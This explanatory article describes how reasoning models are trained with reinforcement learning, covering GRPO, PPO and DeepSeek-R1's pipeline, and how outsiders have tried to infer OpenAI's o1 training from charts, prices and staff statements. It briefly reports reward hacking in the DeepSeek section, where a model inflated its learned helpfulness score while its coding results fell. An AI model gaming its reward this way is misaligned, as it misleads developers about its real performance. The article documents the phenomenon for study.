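# Inferring how a closed reasoning model was trained with reinforcement learning

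## How reinforcement learning produces a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI launched the first, o1, in September 2024, and developers generally credit reinforcement learning (RL) for this type of model. In RL the model produces attempts at a problem, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

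Many of the best-known reasoning models are closed, meaning that outsiders can use them but the developer doesn't release the weights (the numbers that make up the model) or the training method. Often the only public information about the training is that the developer used reinforcement learning (RL). This leaves open which problems the model practised on, what scored its attempts and how long the training ran. It also leaves open whether most of the reasoning came from RL, since a model can also learn to reason by imitating text that another model wrote. Developers make these choices separately, and each one enters at a particular point in the training.

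### One training step

Developers start with a base model, a network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from trillions of tokens of text. Some apply RL directly to the base model. Others first use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate chosen example responses, in this case worked solutions that show the reasoning leading to an answer.

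An RL step then takes a problem, say a competition question whose answer is 204. The current model writes several complete attempts at it. Each attempt is a rollout, and because the model samples its words at random the rollouts differ: some end in 204 and others don't. A grader, which may be a short program or another language model, reads each rollout and returns a number, the reward. An update rule adjusts the weights so that the text of the better rollouts becomes more probable and the text of the worse ones less. The next step uses new problems and the slightly changed model. (In practice each step handles a batch of problems at once.)

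In RL, the model being trained is called the policy. The problem, the grader and any tools the model may use make up an environment. For a maths question, the environment is little more than the question and an answer key, while a coding agent needs a software repository, a terminal and a set of tests.

Each reinforcement learning step reinforces only text that the current model wrote, not text that someone supplied. This is the main difference from supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

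### Where the reward comes from

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, groups the training methods applied after the base model by how they score the model's outputs. Supervised fine-tuning trains on example texts and doesn't score outputs, while preference tuning scores them with a learned model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which contributed most to producing reasoning models, scores them with a program.

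A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the checks used to train R1, the reasoning model of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model has to put a maths answer in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a program can compare it with the reference answer. A matching answer gets a reward of 1, and any other answer gets 0. For code, a compiler runs the model's answer against prepared test cases. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training problems because their correctness is hard to determine, according to the paper's supplement.

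No such check exists for writing, advice or politeness, so developers score responses with a learned reward model, a separate network trained on judgements of which responses are better. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each pair four times with the order shuffled, and the team kept only the pairs with a clear winner. A second reward model, for safety, was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. A model can learn to exploit flaws in a learned reward model, getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend. This is called reward hacking. The supplement documents one run in which the helpfulness score climbed over several hundred steps while the model's results on competitive programming fell. Developers can also use a hybrid of the program and the learned judge, in which a language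 model compares the response with a known answer. DeepSeek found this method robust for short, well-defined answers.

All of these can be outcome rewards, which score the final result. A process reward scores each intermediate step. DeepSeek tried process rewards but decided against using them in large-scale RL. According to the supplement, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to tell whether a step is correct, and using a learned model to grade steps makes reward hacking more likely. But an outcome reward credits the whole text of a successful rollout, including dead ends. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the R1 paper for Nature, disputes on these grounds that such training teaches a model a sound process.

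Developers often add smaller terms to the reward, such as a length penalty, which lowers the reward for long rollouts. How long a model reasons can therefore be partly a product decision. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a later model family from the same company, describes three reasoning modes. The team used different length penalties and context windows for each mode during RL so that their typical reasoning lengths would differ.

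### From rewards to new weights

Write $\pi_\theta(o\mid q)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces output $o$ in reply to question $q$, and $r(o)$ for the reward. The aim is a higher average reward. The policy-gradient theorem gives the direction in which to move the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r(o)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(o)-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o\mid q)\big]$$

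The algorithm samples some outputs and computes, for each one, the change in weights that would make it more probable. It then scales that change by the output's reward minus a baseline, $r(o)-b$, so the change reverses when the reward is below the baseline. The baseline can be any number that does not depend on the particular output, and subtracting it reduces noise without altering the average direction of the change. The difference $r(o)-b$ is called the advantage, and algorithms differ mostly in how they estimate it.

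Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual choice for training chatbots on human preferences, gets its baseline from a second network called a value model. The value model uses a partly written response to predict the reward to come, so different tokens in the same response can have different advantages. It is usually about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot to the memory and compute needed for training. The reward is also hard to predict for reasoning models, according to the supplement, because a long chain of thought may later retract earlier claims. A half-finished attempt is therefore a poor guide to the final score.

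Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the value model. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same question and compares them with each other:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in rollout $i$ gets the same advantage $A_i$. Because the advantage depends only on how a rollout's reward compares with those of the other rollouts for the same question, GRPO usually needs more samples per question than PPO, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

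If two of eight rollouts are correct, and correct rollouts get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times 0.75}\approx 0.433$. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.433\approx +1.73$ and each wrong one gets $(0-0.25)/0.433\approx -0.58$, so the eight advantages sum to zero. The update pushes strongly towards each correct rollout and weakly away from each wrong one. Rarer outcomes get more weight. If only one of the eight rollouts were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, and if only one were wrong, its advantage would be −2.65.

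If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Kambhampati notes in Science News that the method therefore needs a base model that already finds the right answer some of the time.

Plain GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which removes their scale, so rewards of 0 and 1 give exactly the same advantages as rewards of −1 and +10. Someone testing the finished model's behaviour therefore could not tell which of the two schemes was used. The division can also magnify a small term. On problems that the model has mastered, even a small length penalty becomes the entire training signal. For example, if all eight rollouts are correct and the penalty takes 0.1 off one long one, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38.

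The full GRPO objective adds two restraints:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of rollout $i$ under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. The clip, which GRPO takes from PPO, removes the incentive to push that ratio far from 1 based on a single batch. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model, usually an earlier copy of the policy. The coefficient $\beta$ controls the strength of the penalty, and a large $\beta$ keeps the trained model close to its starting point in style and behavior.

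PPO normally penalizes drift at every token, as part of the reward. Longer responses therefore accumulate a larger penalty, which the supplement suggests may hold back the growth of the chain of thought. Length also matters in the version of GRPO that *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out, because the objective divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens. Each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens is then penalized a tenth as much as it would be in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. According to Verma, a variant called Dr. GRPO is meant to remove this bias towards length.

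DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on a set of maths problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with one setting at its default value, but came close after tuning. This is a single comparison at a modest scale, but it suggests that accuracy alone would not reveal which algorithm a developer used.

### DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero

DeepSeek posted the preprint *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025, and Nature published the peer-reviewed version that September. Its training recipe remains a natural reference because the paper reports the rewards, problem counts, settings and intermediate models' scores. Where the two versions differ, the figures below come from the peer-reviewed one.

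R1-Zero is the simpler of the two models. The team skipped SFT and applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. The reward gave equal weight to a correct result and to putting the reasoning and the answer inside the prescribed tags. It did not depend on the content of the reasoning. Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question. The KL coefficient was 0.001, and the team replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the policy could move far from the base model with little penalty. Training ran for 10,400 steps. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, with a jump at about step 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum length of a rollout from 32,768 tokens to 65,536.

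Even this account leaves the size of the problem set unclear. At 32 questions per step, the run drew about 333,000 questions, counting repeats. Guo and colleagues say this was 1.6 passes through the data, which implies a set of about 208,000 questions, but the supplement lists about 80,000 reasoning problems. The list may describe a different version of the set.

R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning and did poorly on general writing. To build R1, the team used a longer pipeline:

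1. **Cold-start SFT.** R1-Zero generated solutions to thousands of problems, and filters kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational first-person style, a language model rewrote more in the same manner, and people checked the results. Fine-tuning the base model on this material gave a checkpoint named Dev1.
2. **RL on reasoning.** The settings resembled R1-Zero's, with an extra reward for the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language. The result was Dev2.
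3. **A second SFT stage.** The model from the RL stage generated solutions, the team kept the correct ones (about 600,000), and it added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other general tasks. Training on this set gave Dev3.
4. **RL on everything.** This stage took 1,700 steps. The learned reward models for helpfulness and safety came in only for the last 400, because longer exposure to them led to reward hacking. The outcome was R1.

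| Model | Last stage of training | AIME 2024 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL only | 77.9 | 50.0 | 1,444 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Cold-start SFT | 59.0 | 57.5 | 1,534 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | RL on reasoning | 74.0 | 63.5 | 1,687 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | Second SFT | 78.1 | 64.6 | 1,746 | 62.1 |
| R1 | RL on everything | 79.8 | 65.9 | 2,029 | 87.6 |

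LiveCodeBench and Codeforces test programming, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers on general requests. The AlpacaEval score improved most during the last RL stage.

According to the supplement, the second SFT stage, which produced Dev3, started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base and not from Dev2. Dev3 therefore had no RL on reasoning problems itself. It only learned to imitate the filtered output of a model trained with that RL, which is distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), and it scored higher on AIME than that model. R1 was trained with reinforcement learning, but it inherits the long reasoning-focused RL stage in this indirect way, so much of what RL contributed reached the final weights through text that the model learned to imitate.

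The contrast is sharper for smaller models. A Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters, which DeepSeek trained with more than 10,000 steps of RL, reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. A Qwen model of the same size, fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples without RL, reached 72.6%. High reasoning scores are therefore poor evidence that a model went through RL.

The results of RL also depend on the base model. DeepSeek's early attempts with a 7-billion-parameter and a 16-billion-parameter model brought no meaningful gain on AIME, and only larger models improved. DeepSeek-V3-Base had also been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, along with web pages that contained answers from OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it did not include deliberately. RL could therefore have merely brought out reasoning that the base model had absorbed from o1 or related models. DeepSeek responds with an experiment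 on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released a month before o1. After about 10,000 steps of RL, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version. This partly answers the concern about leaked reasoning text, but it doesn't show how much of R1's ability was already latent in its base model.

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model new solutions or only makes existing ones more reliable. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which the base model catches up with its RL-trained version when both get many tries per problem. This suggests that RL adds no new solutions. Other studies in the survey found solutions after RL that the base model never produced. A proposed explanation for both results is that RL can help a model solve new problems when earlier training has taught it the component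 skills. If so, determining what RL contributed to a closed model requires knowing how the model was trained beforehand.

### What later recipes kept and changed

The open recipes of 2026 mostly still compare rollouts within a group but drop the KL penalty. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that recent large open RL systems have converged on this omission. *K2-Horizon* (2026), *NeMo-DCR* (2026) and *HybridResearcher* (2026) also leave the penalty out. *NeMo-DCR* uses 64 questions per step and eight rollouts per question, the same group size as in the worked example above. *HybridResearcher* uses groups of five and has no explicit length penalty.

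Problems are increasingly selected during training. *HybridResearcher* excludes groups in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, because their advantages are zero. It also retires a task after one fully solved group or three consecutive fully failed groups. As a result, fewer problems change the model than the developer collected, and which ones do depends on what the model could do at each point in training.

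Training methods have changed for agents, which are models that act through tools over many turns. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that GRPO has to wait for the slowest rollout in each group, which leaves hardware idle when tasks are long. Several teams now generate rollouts and update weights at the same time, although the model then learns from rollouts generated by a slightly older version of itself. *K2-Horizon* also penalises malformed, invented or repeated tool calls, which R1's reward did not.

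*DeepSeek-V4* describes the largest departure from the older pipeline. DeepSeek still trains specialist models with SFT followed by GRPO, but it replaced the mixed RL stage with on-policy distillation, in which the student model generates text and learns to match a teacher model's probabilities on that text. A company could truthfully say that it trained such a model with RL, even though the last stage of training was imitation. These recipes are open, and closed developers may use similar or different ones.

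### The separate unknowns

If a model was successfully trained with reinforcement learning, its developer must have had a grader whose scores differed between attempts at the same problem, and the starting model must have earned at least partial credit some of the time. Seven other things about the training remain unknown. They vary independently enough that evidence about one is rarely evidence about another. For example, DeepSeek could have kept every reward in R1 and changed the algorithm, or kept the algorithm and changed the graders' input.

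| Unknown | What an outsider would have to establish | Published answer for DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Which model the training started from, and how much reasoning text it had already read | DeepSeek-V3-Base; web pages and e-books, some with answers from OpenAI's models |
| SFT data | Whether the model imitated worked solutions, how many, and who or what wrote them | Thousands of cold-start examples, then about 800,000, most of them output from an RL-trained checkpoint |
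| Environments | Which problems, tools and graders the model practised with | About 26,000 maths, 17,000 coding, 22,000 science and 15,000 logic problems, plus general requests; no search engine or calculator |
| Reward | What earned a high score, and what cost points | Correctness and format; language consistency; learned models for helpfulness and safety |
| Algorithm | How rewards became weight changes, including group size, clipping and KL penalty | GRPO with 16 rollouts per question and a KL coefficient of 0.001 |
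| Amount of training | How many steps and rollouts, and how much computing | 10,400 steps for R1-Zero and 1,700 for R1's last stage; 147,000 GPU hours for both models and the SFT data, base model excluded |
| Treatment of the chain of thought | Whether people edited it, whether a grader read it, and whether users see it | Annotators restyled the cold-start examples; the language and safety rewards covered the reasoning, the helpfulness reward only the final summary |

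## Starting from the public record: the guesses about OpenAI's o1

DeepSeek published enough to fill in every row of the table above. Someone studying a closed model has to infer the answers from system cards (the safety reports that come with a release), staff statements, charts, prices, token counts, user controls, purchases of training material and press reports. Gathering this evidence takes little time, but assessing it is harder because even accurate evidence may fit several training methods.

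The value of a piece of evidence depends on how much its source knew and on how likely the evidence would be if a rival explanation were true. The usual measure of the second is the likelihood ratio, which divides the probability of an observation under one explanation by its probability under another. OpenAI's statement that it trained o1 with RL comes from the best possible source. But OpenAI would have said the same whether it rewarded each reasoning step or only the final answer, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the statement doesn't help decide between the two.

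| Evidence | What it can establish | Why it often fits several training methods |
|---|---|---|
| System card | That a general kind of training took place | Developers reuse the same wording for different models |
| Staff statement | What the team tried and what surprised it | Staff have to keep the details secret |
| Published chart | How scores rose with computing power | The axes may lack units, and the developer may not explain how it varied the computing power |
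| Price | What customers pay for each token | It includes profit, and a large model or long outputs also raise it |
| Token count | How much text the developer bills for | Discarded drafts may not appear on the bill |
| User control | That reasoning length can change on request | Prompts, length penalties and search can all provide this |
| Purchase of training environments | That the developer had certain problems available | It may alter them, discard them or keep them for testing |
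| Press report | Code names, dates and leads to follow up | Sources are often anonymous, and terms such as "new base model" are loose |

### What a system card leaves open

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has a typical training section. OpenAI names broad sources of data: the public internet, third-party partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. It says its reasoning models learn to reason through RL, and they learn to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognize their mistakes.

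This answers none of the seven questions in the table on R1. OpenAI doesn't identify the base model or say whether the model first imitated worked solutions. It also doesn't disclose the environments, rewards, algorithm or number of training steps, or whether a grader read the chain of thought. More than one reward can teach a model to recognize its mistakes. R1-Zero, for example, learned to re-examine its work although its reward covered only the final result and the format.

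The wording has also barely changed since 2024, when OpenAI's launch post for o1 described a model that learns to correct its mistakes and to try a different approach when one fails. The training section of the card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* (2026) opens the same way as the one for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's training presumably changed a lot over that period, so readers can't learn much about it from text that stayed the same.

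The evaluation sections of the GPT-5.4 card are more informative. OpenAI says that its tests for prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in a tool's output) come from the same data it used for training. The training problems therefore included simulated attacks on email connectors and function calls. On destructive actions, OpenAI says it trained agents to undo their own changes after long rollouts while leaving simulated user work intact. This partly describes an environment in which the workspace contains someone else's edits and the task can lead the agent to delete them. OpenAI also trained the model to follow a confirmation policy that developers can write themselves. It doesn't say what reward it used in any of these cases, or how much of the resulting behavior came from SFT.

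### Lambert's first reconstruction

OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024 with a two-panel chart of its accuracy on the AIME mathematics exam. In the left panel, accuracy rose with the computing power (compute) used for RL. In the right panel, it rose with the compute used for answering, often called test-time compute. The horizontal axes were logarithmic and had no numbers.

Nathan Lambert, who wrote the textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback mentioned earlier, tried to work out the method that month in *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*, a post in his newsletter, Interconnects. He concluded that OpenAI had trained o1 with process rewards, which score each reasoning step. He also thought that o1 searched while answering by writing several candidates for the next step, rating them and continuing from a good one.

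Lambert's case for process rewards was partly theoretical. A single score for a very long answer does little to show where the answer went wrong, and OpenAI had already published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a paper on models that score individual steps. His case for search came from the price. OpenAI charged \$15 per million input tokens and \$60 per million output tokens for o1-preview, the version it released first, and customers also paid for reasoning tokens they couldn't see. Lambert considered this very expensive, but he thought o1 was no larger than GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, because it would make little sense to try RL on a bigger model first. If the model was not large, something else had to be using the compute, and he guessed that o1 generated candidate steps in parallel.

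Lambert read the right panel of the chart as further evidence. It seemed to show that OpenAI could control test-time compute, and changing the number of candidates per step would be a natural way to do so. The few chains of thought OpenAI had published also contained phrases such as "Wait, is that right". Lambert thought a model that writes one token after another would tend to stick with its errors, so these corrections suggested that something was grading the steps.

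The price is the weakest part of this argument. A company with no direct competitor can charge far more than its costs. Long outputs are also expensive to serve even without search, because the hardware has to keep the earlier text in memory and read it for every new token, which leaves room for fewer users at once. In *How far can reasoning models scale*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the compute used in AI, instead takes o1's high running costs as a sign that it was probably bigger than R1. High costs could come from a large model that writes one chain or a small model that writes several.

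Lambert also reported evidence against search. An OpenAI representative had told developers that o1 was a "model" and "not a system". Lambert noted that the published chains only moved forward, and that charging by the token would be awkward if each step needed a varying number of calls to a separate reward model. He suggested that a single network might both write the steps and score them. This made his account compatible with OpenAI's statement, but it also meant the statement was no longer evidence against search.

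### Four candidates and a roadmap

The computer scientist Sasha Rush set out a wider range of options in a lecture called *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*. Lambert took up the lecture in December 2024, in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*. Rush had four "suspects":

- Guess and check. The model writes many solutions, a checker picks out the successful ones, and the model trains on them.
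- Process rewards. A learned model scores partial solutions, and these scores guide the training.
- Search in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. The system explores a tree of possible continuations, spends more effort on promising branches and trains the model on the results.
- Learning to correct. The training text contains wrong turns followed by recoveries, so the model learns to repair its own mistakes.

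All four can produce a model that writes a single chain of thought when it answers. A reader commenting on Interconnects described how search might do this. During training, the developer could generate several answers, choose the best with a reward model, and then write a chain that starts with a rejected answer and switches to the preferred one. A model trained on such text would not need to search when it answers. So even if o1 doesn't search when it answers, OpenAI may still have used search to train it.

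In *Scaling of Search and Learning*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), mostly at Fudan University in Shanghai, laid out a roadmap for reproducing o1. It has four components: preparing the model, designing the reward, searching for good solutions, and learning from what the search finds. Search is central to the roadmap, which proposes using it both during training and when the model answers questions.

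Zeng and colleagues took their evidence about o1 from OpenAI's published examples, in which they identified six behaviours, including breaking a task into parts, proposing alternatives and self-correction. The examples show that o1 behaves in these ways, but not that search is responsible. Zeng and colleagues didn't derive search from the examples. They chose it to implement o1's thinking because it benefits from more compute and had worked in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. That may be a reasonable basis for an engineering plan, but it is an assumption about OpenAI's method. They also warned that more search at answer time can make results worse, because it can lead to text unlike anything the reward model saw in training.

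### How one chart fits both accounts

By December, Lambert had reversed his first reconstruction. He now argued that OpenAI trained o1 with a great deal of RL on problems with checkable answers, that the reward depended on the outcome, and that the finished model wrote one long chain of thought. In his view, the only search was the trial and error of RL itself. He dropped process rewards and search from Rush's list and kept "guess and check" and "learning to correct".

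This required another explanation for the right panel of OpenAI's chart. Under the search account, OpenAI sets the number of candidate steps to 1, then 2, then 4 and so on, runs the whole exam at each setting, and plots accuracy against compute.

Under the single-chain account, OpenAI could have made the same plot without a setting to control answer length, by asking the same model each question many times. Because the model samples its words at random, one answer to a question might take 3,000 tokens and another 30,000. OpenAI could then have grouped the answers by length, calculated each group's accuracy and plotted the groups from shortest to longest. The curve would rise if longer answers were correct more often.

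Lambert added that the comparison needs enough answers to each question. Otherwise the long answers would come mostly from hard questions, which a model gets wrong more often, and that alone could bend the curve downwards. He also mentioned a third possibility, a prompt that tells the model how long it may reason.

All of these procedures can produce a rising line, so the chart does little to distinguish search from a single chain. It does count against some simpler methods, such as majority voting, in which the model answers many times and the most common answer is chosen. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, reports in his slides for a Stanford course, *RL for LLMs* (2026), that voting raised the score of Google's Minerva model on a set of maths problems from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the gains levelled off before 100 samples. OpenAI's curve kept rising across a roughly hundredfold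 increase in compute, which voting alone would probably not achieve.

In September, Lambert had thought self-correction would be odd in a model that writes one token after another, but he now had new evidence. His team had trained an open model, Tülu 3, with outcome rewards only. When they trained it for longer than was useful, it began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one chain, although the run didn't produce a coherent general reasoner.

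Lambert's new account still allowed for some feedback on the steps. He suspected that when an attempt failed, OpenAI had other language models find where it went wrong and write a better next step for the model to continue from. He called this very close in spirit to process rewards, though it would apply only to some steps of failed attempts. He also thought OpenAI might have used process rewards to create its early examples. Evidence against process rewards on every step would not rule out either of these uses.

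### DeepSeek's negative results

The R1 preprint followed in January 2025. It contained an unusual section on methods that had failed, two of which Lambert had initially attributed to OpenAI.

Besides the problems described earlier, DeepSeek found that process rewards brought little benefit in RL relative to the extra compute they required, part of which was used to retrain the reward model. They were, however, useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search.

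DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the kind of search AlphaGo used. It prompted the model to divide its answers into tagged steps so that the search had places to branch. A value model guided the search towards solutions. DeepSeek then trained both the policy and the value model on those solutions and repeated the process.

The number of possible continuations grows far faster in text than in chess, where each position has a limited number of legal moves. DeepSeek capped how far the search could expand each branch, but the search then tended to settle on mediocre solutions. The value model was also hard to train to judge partial reasoning, and because it guided every step, its errors affected everything that followed. DeepSeek concluded that search could improve answers when paired with a value model trained in advance, but that the company had not found a way to make the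 model steadily better through its own search.

These results and R1's success show that a simple method suffices, so a model like o1 could have been trained without process rewards or tree search. DeepSeek's failures with those two techniques make it somewhat more likely that OpenAI used the simple method, since OpenAI would have faced the same obstacles. But OpenAI had more compute and had studied process rewards for longer, and DeepSeek itself cautioned that its failures did not mean the techniques could not work.

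### What OpenAI's staff said

Some of the best evidence on o1 appeared soon after the launch, in interviews and talks by the people who built it. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown recalled long discussions about how to get a model to backtrack and recognize its errors. Eventually the team decided to try just having the model think for longer, "at least as a baseline", and the abilities appeared "almost emergently". Lightman said the team had earlier built several special-purpose systems for mathematics, and that a model trained with the new method beat them all. He hadn't expected a model that predicts one token at a time to backtrack.

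Three other researchers gave a talk on 3 October 2024, which OpenAI published as *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024). Giambattista Parascandolo said that people rarely write down their inner monologue, so the solution was to have the model develop its own way of reasoning through RL. Ahmed El-Kishky described thinking as exploring "within the context itself", meaning in the text the model is writing. An audience member asked how o1 decides how much compute to use on a question, and was told that it was up to the model for now, though users might later get a setting for it.

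These statements are strong evidence that the ordinary version of o1 did not branch at every step. In Lambert's first account, the number of candidates per step was fixed for users. A researcher who knew of such a mechanism probably wouldn't describe the model as exploring within its own context and choosing how long to think.

The staff revealed much less about the reward. "Emergent" suggests that nobody wrote backtracking into the system by hand. But a model rewarded for each correct step could also discover that backtracking increases its reward, so the word doesn't rule out process rewards. Lightman was also lead author on *Let's Verify Step by Step*, so the o1 team had the relevant expertise. He didn't say in the podcast which methods the special-purpose systems had used or which parts of them were kept.

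Later statements are consistent with OpenAI having used a simple method, but don't confirm it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* reports that Nat McAleese of OpenAI described the o-series models as "just" large language models with RL, and attributed the improvement from o1 to o3 to more RL. In his Stanford slides, Brown uses DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm and R1-Zero to explain RL for reasoning. OpenAI's method may well be similar, but someone who had to keep it secret would use a published example either way.

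A product accurately described as "one model" may still make several attempts in parallel. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run in a setting that uses parallel test-time compute. OpenAI's published results can also depend on how many attempts the model gets. In the October talk, El-Kishky said that a version of o1 adapted for programming ranked in the 49th percentile at the International Olympiad in Informatics with 50 submissions per problem and reached the gold-medal level with 10,000. An investigator who assumed that the gold-medal score came from one chain of thought per problem would greatly overestimate how much RL had improved the model.

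The ordinary o1 product almost certainly generated a single chain of thought, and much of the reward in training very probably came from checkable outcomes. The idea that training used tree search now has little support. It remains unclear whether OpenAI also scored individual steps at some point. Lambert's second account was better than his first, but it became convincing because of the staff statements and R1, not because he found anything new in the price or the chart. The most useful staff statements were already public when he wrote it.

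### How much reinforcement learning

Public evidence on the amount of RL is mostly about ratios between models. When OpenAI launched o3 in April 2025, it showed a chart of AIME scores against training compute for o1 and o3. The chart shows the final version of o3 at ten times the compute of o1, but the presenters didn't explain what the compute axis measured.

Epoch AI argues that the chart shows RL compute, not total training compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart has a ten-thousandth of o3's compute but scores about 25% on AIME. A model with so little total training could hardly solve any AIME problems. Total compute would also imply that OpenAI had trained many versions of o1 on base models whose pretraining had barely begun, which makes little sense. This is a good inference because the chart would look very different if it showed total compute.

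In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord used the same charts to compare the effects of training and thinking time. According to Ord, each panel of the original o1 chart covers a hundredfold increase in compute, which a later version with numbers on the axes confirms. That increase in test-time compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. RL compute therefore has to grow by about twice as many factors of ten for the same gain. On the o3 chart, accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, which fits the same pattern.

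In the middle of the range, the gain in percentage points is roughly

$$\Delta \approx 30\log_{10}k_{\text{test}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \Delta \approx 15\log_{10}k_{\text{RL}}$$

where $k_{\text{test}}$ and $k_{\text{RL}}$ are the factors by which test-time compute and RL compute increase. Setting the two gains equal gives $k_{\text{RL}}=k_{\text{test}}^2$. A tenfold increase in RL is then worth about as much as a threefold increase in thinking. Ord found that o3 matched o1's performance with about a third of the tokens, as the formula predicts.

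Ord then applied the pattern to GPT-5, for which OpenAI had published no RL curve. On programming and science tests, o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same score. Ord suggests this would fit another tenfold increase in RL. The evidence is much weaker here, because the estimate depends on RL having caused the whole improvement. GPT-5 may also have had a better base model, better training problems or a stronger penalty for long answers. If such changes accounted for half the gain in points, the formula would give a threefold increase in RL.

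Absolute amounts are harder to estimate because OpenAI has never put a scale on the o1 axis. Epoch AI used R1 as a rough stand-in, since the two models had similar benchmark scores. Ege Erdil had earlier estimated that R1's RL took about $6\times10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), which would have cost about \$1 million and required generating about 2 trillion tokens.

DeepSeek has since published figures that can be used to check the estimate. R1-Zero's training produced 512 rollouts per step. If every rollout had reached the maximum length, the whole run would have come to about 0.21 trillion tokens, a tenth of the estimate. R1's own RL stages added more tokens, but the compute estimate also looks too high. Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute* puts the peak speed of DeepSeek's H800 chips at $9.89\times10^{14}$ FLOP per second for 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed, the 147,000 GPU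 hours that DeepSeek reported for both models would come to $5.2\times10^{23}$ FLOP. Epoch AI assumes that RL achieves only 5% to 20% of the peak, which would give between $2.6\times10^{22}$ and $1.0\times10^{23}$ FLOP. Lower-precision arithmetic would raise these figures somewhat, but the estimate was still probably several times too high, and any estimate for o1 that relied on it had the same error.

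We could infer little about o1 from even a correct figure for R1, because the amount of RL compute can differ by a factor of more than a thousand between models with strong scores. Epoch AI estimates about $10^{23}$ FLOP for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, an Nvidia model that scores about as well as o1 and R1. The figure for Microsoft's smaller Phi-4-reasoning is about $4\times10^{19}$ FLOP, based on 90 steps with 64 problems each, eight rollouts per problem and a guess of 10,000 tokens per rollout. Before RL, both developers used SFT on reasoning text from other models, R1 in Nvidia's case and o3-mini in Microsoft's.

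Statements from other companies give only loose limits on the scale of RL training. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that all developers were still spending little on the RL stage, and that raising this spending from \$0.1 million to \$1 million brought huge gains. Epoch AI notes that he may not have had particular models in mind and was presumably guessing about his competitors. But Ord describes a chart from xAI's July 2025 launch of Grok 4 which suggests that the model's RL used about as much compute as its pre-training, the stage in which the base model learns to predict text.

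| Estimate | Basis | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| o3 had 10 times o1's RL compute | OpenAI's launch chart | The axis shows RL compute |
| GPT-5 had 10 times o3's RL compute | GPT-5 needs a third of the tokens | RL caused the whole gain, and o1's trade-off still holds |
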